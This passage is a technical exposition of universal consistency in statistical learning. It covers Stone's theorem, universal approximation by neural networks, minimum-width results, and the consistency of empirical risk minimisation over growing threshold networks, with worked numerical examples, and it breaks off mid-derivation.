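# Universal consistency of neural network classifiers and regression estimators

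## What universal consistency claims

A method that learns to predict from examples is universally consistent if its error approaches the lowest achievable error as the sample grows, whatever probability distribution produced the sample. Statisticians study this property in classification, where the method predicts a category, and in regression, where it predicts a number. Charles Stone proved in 1977 that universally consistent methods exist, and later authors proved that certain neural networks, which compute their predictions from many simple units with adjustable weights, are universally consistent. The guarantee concerns the limit of unlimited data and does not specify a sample size at which the error becomes small.

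### The prediction problem

Let X be a vector of d real numbers, such as the measurements in a medical record, and let Y be a label equal to 0 or 1, such as healthy or ill. The theory treats (X, Y) as random and the training sample (X_1, Y_1), ..., (X_n, Y_n) as n independent draws from its distribution. The learner does not know that distribution, and for classification the theory places no restriction on it.

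Independence, by contrast, is a restrictive assumption. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, give drug discovery as a case that violates it. Chemists pick by hand which compounds to test, so the labelled compounds do not represent any wider population.

Two patients with identical measurements may have different diagnoses, so X need not determine Y. The posterior η(x) is the probability that Y = 1 given X = x. A classifier g assigns 0 or 1 to every x, and its error probability, or risk, is L(g) = P{g(X) ≠ Y}. At a given x, predicting 1 is wrong with probability 1 − η(x) and predicting 0 is wrong with probability η(x). The best choice is therefore 1 where η(x) is at least one half and 0 elsewhere. This is the Bayes classifier g*, and its risk is the Bayes risk

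L* = E min(η(X), 1 − η(X)).

At each point x where a classifier g disagrees with g*, its error probability is |2η(x) − 1| higher than that of g*. The average of this increase over the distribution of X is the excess risk L(g) − L*. The increase is small where η(x) is close to one half and large where the label is nearly certain.

If X is uniform on [0, 1] and η(x) = x, the Bayes classifier predicts 1 when x ≥ 1/2, and its risk L* is the integral of min(x, 1 − x), which is 1/4. No amount of data or computing brings the error below 25 per cent, because the labels are random even when x is known. A classifier that switches from 0 to 1 at threshold t has risk 1/4 + (t − 1/2)², so a threshold of 0.6 adds an average of one error per hundred predictions.

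The Bayes risk L* depends on the distribution of X as well as on η. Devroye, Györfi and Lugosi, in *A Probabilistic Theory of Pattern Recognition* (1996), illustrate this with students who pass a course with probability x/(c + x) after studying x hours a week. If every student studies exactly c hours, L* is 1/2. If the hours are uniformly distributed between 0 and 4c, L* is about 0.306.

In regression Y is a real number with E Y² finite, and the usual measure of a prediction f(X) is the mean squared error E(f(X) − Y)². The regression function m(x) is the average of Y given X = x, and for every f

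E(f(X) − Y)² = E(f(X) − m(X))² + E(m(X) − Y)².

The last term does not involve f, so m is the best predictor, and the excess risk of f is the mean squared distance between f and m. For 0/1 labels, m and η are the same function. In the example above, the lowest squared error is E X(1 − X) = 1/6. The constant guess f = 1/2 has squared error 1/4, so its excess risk is 1/12.

### One distribution, then all of them

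A learning rule turns each sample of size n into a classifier g_n, whose risk L_n = L(g_n) is random because it depends on the sample. The rule is consistent, or weakly consistent, for a given distribution if the expected value of L_n tends to L* as n grows. Because L_n always lies between L* and 1, this is equivalent to convergence in probability, meaning that for every ε > 0, the probability that L_n exceeds L* by more than ε tends to zero. The rule is strongly consistent if L_n tends to L* with probability one, that is, along almost every infinite sequence of training data. Strong consistency implies weak consistency.

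Consistency for a single distribution is easy to achieve. For example, a rule that always predicts 1, whatever the data, is consistent whenever η(x) is at least one half everywhere. A rule is universally consistent if it is consistent for every distribution of (X, Y), and universally strongly consistent if the convergence holds with probability one for every distribution. The regression definitions are the same, except that the squared distance between the estimate m_n and m replaces L_n − L*, and they cover only distributions where E Y² is finite.

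Some authors use "consistent" in a weaker sense. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf, for example, define a notion in which the risk need only approach that of the best function in a class fixed in advance. A linear method can be consistent in this sense even if its risk stays far above L* however large the sample. The rest of this report uses L* as the benchmark.

"Every distribution" includes very badly behaved ones. Devroye and colleagues let X be uniform on [0, 1] with probability 1/2, and otherwise a rational number, the i-th in some list having probability 1/2^(i+1). The label is 1 if X is rational and 0 if not. Rationals lie arbitrarily close to every point, and no finite-precision check on X could determine the label. Yet the nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the training point closest to X, is consistent here. A new rational X has most likely occurred in the data already, so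 its nearest neighbour is an identical point with the same label. The n training points include about n/2 irrational ones but only about log n distinct rational ones, so the nearest neighbour of a new irrational X is almost always irrational too.

Universal consistency means that for every distribution and every ε there is a sample size N beyond which the expected excess risk stays below ε, but N may depend on the distribution. For example, suppose that X is uniform on [0, 1] and Y is the j-th binary digit of X. The label then alternates across 2^j stripes of equal width, and L* = 0. Once n is much larger than 2^j, the nearest-neighbour rule errs only near the edges of stripes, and its error goes to zero. While n is much smaller than 2^j, the nearest training point usually lies many stripes away, so its label carries no information and the rule errs about half the time. Since j can be arbitrarily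 large, no single N works for every distribution in this family. Devroye and colleagues show that no learning rule has a convergence rate that holds for all distributions.

The dependence can hide in a formula that seems to exclude it. If k grows suitably with n, the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which takes a majority vote among the k closest training points, satisfies

P{L_n − L* > ε} ≤ exp(−c n ε²) for all n ≥ N(ε),

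with a constant c > 0. The right-hand side looks like a guarantee for a stated sample size. The trouble is in N(ε), which depends on the unknown distribution.

The stated class of distributions matters too. *Realizable Bayes-Consistency for General Metric Losses* (Tsir Cohen, Hanneke and Kontorovich, 2026) gives an example in which X is uniform on (0, 1) and the loss is the absolute difference. The interval is divided into pieces, the i-th running from 2^(−i) to 2^(−(i−1)), and a fair coin toss for each piece decides whether all labels in it equal 0 or 2^(2i+1). Any finite sample misses infinitely many pieces, and whatever a learner predicts on a missed piece, that piece adds at least 2^i to the risk with probability at least one half. The risk is therefore infinite at every sample size, with probability one, although the Bayes risk is zero. A finite Bayes risk is thus too weak a condition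 when labels are unbounded. Requiring E Y² to be finite excludes the example, since its labels do not have a finite mean.

### Stone's theorem

Before 1977 nobody knew whether a universally consistent rule existed. All earlier consistency proofs had placed conditions on the distribution. Stone's proof had nothing to do with neural networks. It covers local averaging rules, which estimate the posterior at x by a weighted mean of the training labels,

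η_n(x) = W_1(x) Y_1 + ... + W_n(x) Y_n,

and predict 1 where the estimate exceeds one half. The weights depend on x and on the training inputs; in the classification version they are non-negative and sum to one. Stone showed that the rule is universally consistent if the weights meet three conditions for every distribution of X:

1. There is a constant c such that, for every non-negative function f with E f(X) finite, the expected weighted mean of f(X_1), ..., f(X_n) at a new point X is at most c E f(X).
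2. For every distance a > 0, the expected total weight on training points further than a from X tends to zero.
3. The expected value of the largest single weight tends to zero.

The proof shows that η_n approaches η in mean square, which is enough to make the classifier consistent. It compares both functions with an intermediate one, the same weighted mean with each label Y_i replaced by its posterior η(X_i). The difference between η_n and the intermediate function comes only from label noise. Given the inputs, the noise terms are independent with mean zero, so their cross products vanish, and the remaining mean-square error is at most the expected largest weight, which condition 3 sends to zero. The difference between the intermediate function and η arises because the neighbours of x are not exactly at x. Condition 2 makes this difference vanish if η is continuous and zero outside a bounded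 region. A general η may be discontinuous everywhere, but for any distribution of X there are continuous functions of that kind arbitrarily close to η in mean square, and condition 1 ensures that the weighted averaging increases the distance by at most a constant factor. The theorem is universal because this approximation removes the need to assume that η is smooth.

The k-nearest-neighbour rule gives each of the k closest points weight 1/k. Condition 3 then holds if k tends to infinity. Condition 2 holds if k/n tends to zero, because the k-th neighbour then approaches x. Condition 1 holds because, leaving ties aside, a point in Euclidean space can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most kγ others, where γ depends only on the dimension d. The rule, which requires no minimisation, is therefore universally consistent whenever k → ∞ and k/n → 0.

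Both requirements on k matter. With k fixed at 1, the prediction at x copies one noisy label. In the example with η(x) = x, the copied label and the true label are close to two independent tosses of a coin that lands 1 with probability x, so they differ with probability close to 2x(1 − x). This averages 1/3 over the interval, while the Bayes risk is 1/4, and more data does not close the gap. With k too large, the vote includes points far from x. Györfi's lecture notes *Nonparametric Statistics* (2013) illustrate the trade-off with a regression on 200 simulated points around a piecewise polynomial curve, where the squared error is 0.0117 with k = 3, 0.0042 with k = 12 and 0.0099 with k = 50. Stone's conditions constrain only how k behaves as n grows, and both k of order log n and k of order √n satisfy them.

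*Consistent Window Estimation in Nonparametric Regression* (Spiegelman and Sacks, 1980) soon extended universal consistency to window estimates, which average the labels within a set distance of x. *On the Strong Universal Consistency of Nearest Neighbor Regression Function Estimates* (Devroye, Györfi and colleagues, 1994) showed that for bounded Y, with distance ties broken at random, the k-nearest-neighbour estimate converges for every distribution exactly when k → ∞ and k/n → 0, whether convergence is in probability or with probability one. For unbounded Y, the paper's proof of strong convergence also requires k/log n → ∞. *On the strong universal consistency of local averaging regression estimates* (Hansmann, Kohler and Walk, 2017) closed a remaining gap in the strong consistency results for classical kernel estimates, which weight each label by its distance from x.

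The geometry behind condition 1 is special to spaces like R^d. In general metric spaces, where only distances are available, the k-nearest-neighbour rule can fail unless the space has further structure such as finite dimension, as *Universal Bayes consistency* (2019) points out. However, according to *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Hanneke, Kontorovich, Sabato and Weiss proved that universally consistent learners exist in every separable metric space, meaning one in which some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point. This difficulty does not arise in the neural network theorems, where inputs lie in R^d.

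### Networks of fixed and growing size

A feedforward network computes its output in layers. In the simplest case, with one hidden layer of K units, the output at x is

f(x) = c_0 + c_1 σ(a_1·x + b_1) + ... + c_K σ(a_K·x + b_K).

Each unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed activation function σ. Common choices for σ are an S-shaped curve and the rectifier σ(u) = max(u, 0). Training adjusts the weights a_i, b_i and c_i. The width is the number of units in a layer, here K. Deeper networks feed the outputs of one layer into the next, and the depth is the number of layers. A classifier can predict 1 wherever f(x) is at least one half.

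A network of fixed size cannot be universally consistent, and neither can a linear classifier, which splits the space with one hyperplane. For a linear classifier, suppose X is uniform on [0, 1], with label 1 in the middle third and 0 outside it. L* is zero, but a single cut point cannot isolate the middle third, so the best linear classifier errs with probability 1/3 however many examples there are.

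A larger fixed network has the same problem when the distribution has more stripes. With one input and K rectifier units, f consists of at most K + 1 straight pieces, so the predicted label changes at most K + 1 times across the interval. In the striped distribution, Y is the j-th binary digit of X, and the 2^j stripes form 2^(j−1) neighbouring pairs. The network is wrong on exactly half of any pair within which its prediction does not change, so its error is at least ½(1 − (K + 1)/2^(j−1)). With ten units and 256 stripes, the error is at least 45 per cent, although the Bayes risk is zero. Györfi makes the same point about regression, where an estimate with a fixed parametric form can do no better than the best function of that form. A small fixed model will do very well if it can represent the Bayes classifier, but the learner cannot know in advance that it can.

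So the network has to grow with the sample. Statisticians call a sequence of function classes C_1, C_2, ... that grows with n a sieve. The usual way to pick a member of C_n is empirical risk minimisation, which takes the function with the smallest average loss on the training data. For classification the loss counts errors, and for regression it is the squared difference between prediction and response. Without the restriction to C_n, this method could choose the function that returns Y_i at each training point X_i and 0 everywhere else, which has zero training error. In the example with η(x) = x, that function's true error probability is 1/2, because a new X almost surely differs from every training point and half of all labels are 1.

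The excess risk of the chosen classifier g_n then splits into two parts. Write L(C_n) for the lowest risk attainable within the class:

L(g_n) − L* = [L(g_n) − L(C_n)] + [L(C_n) − L*].

The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from choosing a function using finite data. The second is the approximation error, which doesn't depend on the data. In the example with η(x) = x and classifiers that switch from 0 to 1 at a threshold, the approximation error is zero, so the whole excess, (t − 1/2)², is estimation error. With ten units and 256 stripes, almost all of the excess is approximation error. Enlarging the class lowers the approximation error, and for networks this error can reach zero in the limit, since wide enough networks come arbitrarily close to any target. But at a fixed sample size, a larger class contains more functions that fit the sample by chance, so the estimation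 error tends to rise.

For a class of limited complexity, Vapnik and Chervonenkis found bounds on the estimation error that hold for all distributions at once. No such bound exists for the approximation error, which can fall arbitrarily slowly, depending on the distribution.

For a network estimator to be universally consistent, its size must therefore grow without limit, but slowly enough that the estimation error also vanishes. In their textbook, Devroye and colleagues classify networks with a single hidden layer as universally consistent, provided that the parameters are well chosen. They choose the parameters by empirical risk minimisation and do not address how a computer would find the minimum.

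## How growing networks approximate any target

The approximation error of a network estimator must vanish for every distribution, so the growing classes must contain functions arbitrarily close to every possible posterior η, a property called density. A class of functions is dense in a larger class if, for every target in the larger class and every ε > 0, it contains a function within distance ε of the target. Whether a class is dense depends on the distance used.

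In 1989 three papers proved, by different methods, that networks with one hidden layer are dense in the continuous functions on a bounded closed set. Their distance is the uniform one, the largest difference between two functions anywhere on the set. The papers differ in the activation functions σ they admit:

- Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took inputs in the unit cube [0, 1]^d and any continuous σ that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right.
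- Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, required σ to rise from 0 to 1 without ever falling but allowed it to jump, and took any bounded closed set of inputs.
- Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, assumed that σ is continuous, bounded, increasing and not constant, and proved the result for any number of hidden layers from one upwards.

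None of these theorems limits the number of units or the size of the weights.

### A staircase in one dimension

Take η(x) = x on [0, 1] with X uniform, as in the earlier example, and let σ be the threshold function, which is 1 for u ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise. The unit σ(x − t) then jumps from 0 to 1 at t. Nine such units give

f(x) = 0.05 + 0.1 [σ(x − 0.1) + σ(x − 0.2) + ... + σ(x − 0.9)].

Between 0.3 and 0.4, three units are on, so f equals 0.35 while the target rises from 0.3 to 0.4. The error is at most 0.05 in absolute value on this step and on each of the other nine. Within a step the error is spread evenly from −0.05 to 0.05, so its mean square is 0.1²/12 = 1/1200 and its root mean square is about 0.029.

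The classifier that predicts 1 where f is at least one half switches at exactly 0.5, so it agrees with the Bayes classifier. This exact match is partly luck, because it depends on where the steps fall. With eight units and nine equal steps, the middle step has height one half and begins at 4/9, so the classifier switches too early and its excess risk is (1/18)², about 0.003.

With K equally spaced units, the largest error is 1/(2(K + 1)), so 99 units reduce it to 0.005. *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (Mukherjee and Talukdar, 2026) shows that C/ε threshold units, rounded up, keep the error below ε for any target on [0, 1] whose slope never exceeds C. Its staircase takes the target's value at the left end of each step instead of the middle, so it would use 20 units when C = 1 and ε = 0.05.

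When λ is large, σ(λ(x − t)) is close to a jump at t, so smooth S-shaped units give nearly the same approximation as step units. A single rectifier unit reproduces η exactly, because max(x, 0) = x = η(x) on [0, 1].

### Why the sums also work in d dimensions

With d inputs, the threshold unit σ(a·x + b) jumps across the hyperplane a·x + b = 0 and is constant on either side. A sum of units that share the same a is a staircase in the single number a·x, and it can approximate any continuous function of that number. Such functions are called ridge functions. The difficulty is a target like η(x) = x_1 x_2 on the unit square, which depends on both inputs jointly. But

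x_1 x_2 = ¼ (x_1 + x_2)² − ¼ (x_1 − x_2)²,

and both terms on the right are ridge functions. The first rises from 0 to 1 as x_1 + x_2 goes from 0 to 2, and 19 threshold units, with jumps placed so that each step is 0.05 high, stay within 0.025 of it. The second lies between 0 and ¼, falling and then rising as x_1 − x_2 goes from −1 to 1, and 8 units suffice for the same accuracy. A network of 27 units is therefore within 0.05 of the product everywhere on the square.

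Hornik and colleagues handle every continuous target with a similar trick, using cosines in place of squares. On any bounded interval, a staircase of units can follow a cosine as closely as desired, so networks can approximate cos(a·x + b). The product of two cosines is again a sum of cosines,

cos u cos v = ½ cos(u + v) + ½ cos(u − v),

so multiplying two sums of such functions gives another sum of the same kind. The Stone–Weierstrass theorem then applies. It covers any family of continuous functions on a bounded closed set that is closed under addition, multiplication and scaling, can tell any two points apart, and has no point where all its members are zero. Such a family is dense in the continuous functions. Some sum of cosines is thus within ε/2 of the target, and some network is within ε/2 of that sum.

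Cybenko's proof is by contradiction. If the networks were not dense, the Hahn–Banach and Riesz representation theorems would give a nonzero signed measure ν on the cube (one that can take negative as well as positive values) against which every unit integrates to zero. As a unit is made steeper, it approaches the indicator of a half-space, so ν gives every half-space mass zero. The slab between two parallel hyperplanes is a difference of half-spaces, so it also has mass zero. Every bounded function of a·x is a limit of weighted sums of slab indicators, so it too integrates to zero against ν. These functions include sines and cosines, so the Fourier transform of ν is zero. Only the zero measure has that transform, which contradicts the choice of ν as nonzero.

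Funahashi started with a formula, published by Irie and Miyake in 1988, that expresses a function as an integral over infinitely many units, and replaced the integral with a finite sum. The formula requires an activation whose absolute value has a finite integral. An S-shaped curve doesn't meet this condition, but the difference of two shifted copies is a bump that does.

### From continuous functions to any posterior

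The 1989 theorems cover continuous targets, but universal consistency requires more, because the posterior η may be discontinuous, X may be unbounded, and the risk depends on the average distance between f and η under the distribution μ of X. Hornik (1991) proved in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks* that if σ is bounded and not constant, then networks with one hidden layer are dense in L_p(μ) for every finite measure μ on R^d and every p ≥ 1. This space contains the functions f for which the integral of |f|^p with respect to μ is finite, and the distance between f and g is the p-th root of the integral of |f − g|^p. The proof follows Cybenko's, except that the hypothetical measure ν now has a density with respect to μ. Hornik showed that a bounded, non-constant σ rules out every non-zero ν, so the result holds for every finite μ.

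For p = 2, the squared distance from f to the regression function m is the excess risk of f under squared loss, so the approximation error tends to zero as the number of units grows, for every distribution with E Y² finite. For classification, p = 1 is enough, because a classifier that predicts 1 where f ≥ 1/2 disagrees with the Bayes classifier only where f and η lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so its excess risk is at most 2 E|f(X) − η(X)|.

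The rectifier is unbounded, but the difference of two rectifiers, max(u, 0) − max(u − 1, 0), is bounded because it rises from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. Hornik's theorem therefore covers networks built from such pairs.

Continuous units can approximate a discontinuous posterior because of Lusin's theorem, which Cybenko and Hornik and colleagues had already used. For every measurable η, every μ and every δ > 0, there is a closed, bounded set K with μ(K) > 1 − δ such that η restricted to K is continuous. This covers every posterior, since the probabilities would not make sense if η were not measurable. Tietze's extension theorem then gives a continuous function h on all of R^d that equals η on K and lies between 0 and 1. Since h and η differ by at most 1, and only outside K, the mean of (h(X) − η(X))² is at most δ. The remaining step is to approximate the continuous function h.

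In the earlier example, η is 1 on the middle third of [0, 1] and 0 elsewhere. Every continuous function is at least 1/2 away from η in uniform distance, because η jumps by 1. Let h be 1 on the middle third, 0 at points more than 0.015 away from it, and linear in between. Four rectifiers compute h exactly, and its mean-square distance from η is 0.01. Narrower ramps make the mean-square distance as small as desired, but the uniform distance stays at 1.

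The argument also covers the earlier example in which the label records whether X is rational, where the posterior is discontinuous everywhere. Let K consist of the first six rationals in the list and the irrationals that remain after removing a tiny open interval around every rational. The posterior is continuous on K, and h can be a function with six narrow spikes of height 1. Each spike takes three rectifiers, so the classifier uses 18. It mislabels the later rationals, whose total probability is 1/128, and the small share of irrationals under the spikes. If the spikes are narrow enough, its error is below 1 per cent.

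A network f that approximates its target uniformly on a bounded set can still have enormous outputs outside the set. These outputs can raise a classifier's error probability by at most the small probability of landing there, but a few huge values can make the mean squared error large. Hornik's theorem avoids this problem by measuring the approximation error in L_p(μ). Another remedy is to clip f, replacing it with min(max(f, 0), 1), which never increases its distance to a posterior and limits the error outside the set to 1. For regression, the clipping level has to grow because the target may be unbounded.

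### Which activation functions qualify

Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function* that networks with one hidden layer are dense in the continuous functions, in uniform distance on bounded closed sets, if and only if the activation function σ is not a polynomial. They assumed that σ is bounded on every bounded interval and that the closure of its set of discontinuities has length zero.

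Polynomials fail because the sum cannot leave their degree. If σ(u) = u², a network with one input computes a parabola whether it has three units or three thousand. For the converse, the proof first reduces d inputs to one through ridge functions. Suppose then that σ is smooth. The difference quotient

[σ((w + h)x + b) − σ(wx + b)] / h

is a network with two units, and as h shrinks it approaches x σ′(wx + b). Repeating the step k times and setting w = 0 gives x^k times the k-th derivative of σ at b. Since σ is not a polynomial, for each k some b makes that derivative non-zero, so networks can approximate every power of x. They can then approximate every polynomial and, by Weierstrass's theorem, every continuous function on an interval. If σ is not smooth, a sum of many shifted copies approximates a smoothed version of it, to which the same argument applies.

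This proof needs large weights. For the logistic function σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)), a constant plus two units with inner weights 0.1 and −0.1 and b = 1 reproduces x² on [0, 1] to within about 0.001, but the output weights are about −1,100 each. They are this large because the curvature the network needs is a tiny part of each unit's output. A bound on the weights can therefore exclude functions that the same number of units could otherwise approximate.

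The constant b in each unit also matters. Without it, σ(u) = sin u yields only odd functions, and no sum of those approximates cos x on [−1, 1]. Leshno and colleagues also observed that one can construct a continuous σ for which a single unit, c σ(wx + b), comes arbitrarily close to any continuous function on any interval. Such a σ contains a near copy of every target somewhere on the real line. Nobody would use this σ in practice, but it shows that the number of units measures a network's flexibility only when σ is reasonably simple.

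### Growth in depth at fixed width

A sieve can also keep the width fixed and add layers. *Approximating Continuous Functions by ReLU Nets of Minimal Width* (Hanin and Sellke, 2017) establishes the minimum width this requires for networks of rectifiers (ReLUs). With unlimited depth, networks of width d + 1 can uniformly approximate every continuous real-valued function on the d-dimensional unit cube, but networks of width d cannot.

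The extra unit serves as a memory. On the unit cube max(x_i, 0) = x_i, so d rectifiers can pass the inputs from layer to layer unchanged while the last one updates a running value v. For a linear function ℓ(x) plus a constant,

max(v, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) + σ(v − ℓ(x)) and min(v, ℓ(x)) = ℓ(x) − σ(ℓ(x) − v),

so each layer can replace v by its maximum or minimum with a new ℓ. Long enough chains of these updates approximate any continuous function on the cube.

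With one input, width d fails because a network of width 1 composes monotone functions, so its output is monotone at any depth. In the middle-third example, a monotone f therefore errs with probability at least 1/3, as a linear classifier does.

*Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks* (2026) extends the lower bound of d + 1 on width to every continuous monotone activation, including the logistic function and the hyperbolic tangent. Suppose that there are two inputs, and that η is 0 at a point and 1 on a ring around it. Layers of width 2 can bend, stretch and flatten the plane, but they cannot move the point out of the ring. The output is a linear function of the last layer, and no line separates the point's image from the ring's. A third unit adds a dimension, which lets the network lift the point out of the ring.

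This lower bound concerns uniform distance, and for d ≥ 2 it does not show that width d is too small for consistency. In mean square, a network can be wrong on a short arc of the ring, and the point can be pulled out through that gap. The positive result also holds in mean square. Lusin's theorem and a large enough cube reduce the problem to a continuous target, and two more layers of one rectifier each can clip the output to [0, 1]. Rectifier networks of width d + 1 and growing depth therefore have vanishing approximation error for every distribution of (X, Y) with 0/1 labels.

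Later work filled in other activations. Yang, Zhou and Zhou (2025), in *Minimum Width of Deep Narrow Networks for Universal Approximation*, proved bounds for five variants of the rectifier, among them the leaky rectifier, which keeps a slope for negative inputs, and the smooth softplus. For one output their upper and lower bounds meet at d + 1. They also collect earlier results:

- Kidger and Lyons showed in 2020 that width d + 2 suffices for one output with continuous non-polynomial activations, so the logistic function needs either d + 1 or d + 2.
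- The same authors proved that width d + 3 suffices for polynomials other than straight lines. Polynomials fail in a single hidden layer, but each further layer raises the degree.
- Cai showed in 2022 that no activation of any kind works with width below d.
- Park and co-workers found that networks mixing rectifiers with threshold units need a width equal to the larger of d + 1 and the number of outputs.

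The required width can be greater with several outputs. Hanin and Sellke showed that a width of d plus the number of outputs suffices for rectifier networks, and Hwang proved in 2023 that this width, 4, is necessary for two inputs and two outputs.

A deep network can need far fewer units than a shallow one. In the striped distribution, a single hidden layer of rectifiers needs at least 254 units to classify 256 stripes without error. A deep network can repeatedly apply the tent function τ(u) = 2σ(u) − 4σ(u − ½), which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as u goes from 0 to 1. Each application doubles the number of times the output crosses one half, so eight applications give 256 crossings. If x is first shifted by half a stripe, the crossings fall on the stripe edges, and away from those edges one minus the output is at least one half exactly where the label is 1. Eight layers of two rectifiers,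 16 units in all, therefore achieve zero error.

### Network size and the search for weights

No fixed size of rectifier network suffices for all targets. The striped distributions are an example for networks with a single hidden layer. Telgarsky proved a stronger result in 2016, which Mukherjee and Talukdar include in their survey. For every k, there is a rectifier network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that differs by at least 1/64, in average absolute value over the unit cube, from every rectifier network with at most k layers and 2^k units.

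The number of units needed can grow exponentially with the input dimension d. A standard construction for continuous targets divides the unit cube into cells of side δ and uses about (1/δ)^d units, which is ten billion for δ = 0.1 and d = 10. Fewer units are enough if the target is smooth or satisfies Barron's condition on its Fourier transform, but a learner that must work for every distribution cannot assume either.

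The theorems also do not provide a way to find the weights from data. Cybenko's argument shows that a suitable network exists without constructing one. The staircase is explicit, but its heights are values of η, and a learner has only labels. With η(x) = x and 100 training examples, each of the ten steps contains about ten labels, all 0 or 1. Near the middle of the interval, the average of ten such labels has a standard deviation of about 0.16, three times the staircase's largest error. About a thousand examples would reduce the standard deviation to roughly that error, 0.05, but a finer staircase would then be worth using. Hornik and colleagues pointed to sieves as the way to get consistent learning from approximation, with the number of hidden units growing at a controlled rate as examples accumulate.

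## Classifiers that minimise the number of training errors

Growing networks remove the approximation error, but if they grow too fast the estimation error no longer vanishes. Farago and Lugosi (1993), in *Strong Universal Consistency of Neural-Network Classifiers*, found a safe growth rate for networks with one hidden layer of threshold units. Let C_k be the class of classifiers that such networks with k units can produce. The training error L̂_n(g) is the fraction of the n training examples that g misclassifies. Let g_n be a classifier with the smallest training error in C_k, where k = k_n depends on the sample size. If

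k_n → ∞ and k_n log n / n → 0,

then this rule is universally strongly consistent.

The theorem applies to an exact minimiser. Farago and Lugosi also gave an algorithm that finds one in time polynomial in n when k and d are fixed, but its running time is exponential in kd, so it is impractical for the growing networks in the theorem.

### The proof

The approximation error L(C_k) − L* tends to zero because k_n → ∞ and networks of threshold units are dense. It remains to control the estimation error. For any g in C_k,

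L(g_n) − L(g) = [L(g_n) − L̂_n(g_n)] + [L̂_n(g_n) − L̂_n(g)] + [L̂_n(g) − L(g)].

The middle bracket is at most zero because g_n has the smallest training error. Each of the other two is at most the largest gap between training error and true error for any classifier in C_k, so the estimation error is at most twice that gap.

For one classifier chosen before seeing the data, the training error is an average of n independent 0/1 variables, and Hoeffding's inequality says that it misses the true error by more than ε with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). The data determine g_n, however, and C_k has infinitely many members, so adding this probability over the whole class gives no bound. But infinitely many classifiers produce only finitely many labellings of n points. The shatter coefficient S_k(n) is the largest number of different labellings that C_k can produce on any n points. Vapnik and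 Chervonenkis compared the training error with the error on a second, imaginary sample, where again only finitely many labellings are possible, and obtained

P{ largest gap in C_k > ε } ≤ 8 S_k(n) exp(−nε²/32).

For threshold networks the labellings are easy to count. Each hidden unit splits the n points with a hyperplane, which it can do in at most (en/(d + 1))^(d+1) ways. Once the k splits are fixed, each point becomes a string of k bits, and the output unit splits these strings with a hyperplane in k dimensions, in at most (en/(k + 1))^(k+1) ways. Multiplying these counts, as Baum and Haussler did in 1989, gives

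S_k(n) ≤ (en)^w, where w = k(d + 1) + (k + 1) = kd + 2k + 1.

The exponent w is the number of weights in the network. Since the estimation error is at most twice the largest gap,

P{ L(g_n) − L(C_k) > ε } ≤ 8 (en)^w exp(−nε²/128).

The logarithm of the right-hand side is log 8 + w(1 + log n) − nε²/128. If k_n log n / n tends to zero with d fixed, the term in w is eventually less than half of nε²/128, and the bound is then below 8 exp(−nε²/256). The probabilities therefore have a finite sum over n, so by the Borel–Cantelli lemma, with probability one, the estimation error exceeds ε at only finitely many sample sizes. Applying this to ε = 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shows that the estimation error tends to zero with probability one.

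The argument uses few properties of hyperplanes, and Krzyzak, Linder and Lugosi (1996) adapted it in *Nonparametric Estimation and Classification Using Radial Basis Function Nets* to units that output 1 inside an ellipsoid and 0 outside. It depends mainly on the VC dimension V of the sets that a single unit can mark out, which is the largest number of points that the sets can label in every possible way. The exponent w becomes k(V + 1) + 1. Half-spaces have V = d + 1, which gives the exponent above, and ellipsoids have V at most d² + d + 2. The condition on k_n stays the same, but the constants change. With d = 10 and 100 units, the exponent rises from 1,201 to 11,301.

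### The condition in numbers

The choice k_n = √n satisfies the theorem's conditions. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the network has 100 hidden units and k_n log n / n is only about 0.09. Each unit has ten input weights and a constant, and replacing k_n with the total number of these parameters, 1,100, raises the ratio to about 1. Including the 101 output weights raises it to 1.1.

The bound is useless at this sample size. The term w(1 + log n) is about 12,000, while nε²/128 is only about 78 even for ε = 1. For ε = 0.1 the bound drops below 1 only when n reaches about 24 trillion. Loose constants explain only part of this. Baum showed in 1988 that the VC dimension V_k of the class C_k is at least kd for even k, and it is at most 2w log₂(ew). For 100 units and ten inputs, V_k is between 1,000 and about 28,000. No method of choosing a classifier from C_k can guarantee, over all distributions,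 an estimation error below a constant times √(V_k/n), which here is at least that constant times √(1,000/10,000) ≈ 0.32.

If k stays fixed, the estimation error still vanishes, but the approximation error can remain, as it does for the fixed rectifier networks on the striped distributions. For every class of finite VC dimension and every ε > 0, there is a distribution on which the best classifier in the class has excess risk above ½ − ε.

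If k_n = n, the training error no longer distinguishes good classifiers from bad ones. Let X be uniform on the ten-dimensional unit cube, and let Y = 1 with probability 1/4 whatever X is. Always predicting 0 is optimal, and L* = 1/4. In a sample of 10,000, about 7,500 points are labelled 0, and these can be divided into about 750 groups of ten. Each group determines a hyperplane, which with probability one contains no other training point. Two threshold units can mark out a thin slab around each hyperplane, so about 1,500 units suffice for a classifier that predicts 0 inside the slabs and 1 everywhere else. If the slabs are thin enough, this classifier makes no training errors and is therefore a minimiser, but its error probability approaches 3/4 as the slabs get thinner. Placing the slabs around the points labelled 1 instead gives another minimiser, whose error probability approaches 1/4.

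This example already works with k_n equal to 15 per cent of n. The theorem does not cover values of k_n between n/log n and a constant fraction of n.

### Choosing the number of units from the data

A schedule such as k_n = √n ignores the sample. In the middle-third example, two threshold units represent the Bayes classifier exactly, and further units only add estimation error. A complexity penalty lets the data choose k. For each k, find the classifier g_(n,k) with the smallest training error in C_k, then pick the k that minimises

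L̂_n(g_(n,k)) + r_k, where r_k = √(32 V_k log(en) / n).

Statisticians call this structural risk minimisation. It is universally strongly consistent if the approximation error tends to zero as k grows, every V_k is finite and the sum of e^(−V_k) over k is finite.

The penalty has exactly the size that makes the Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality hold for all k at once. The shatter coefficient is at most about n^(V_k), so the probability that some classifier in C_k has a true error more than ε above its penalised training error is at most

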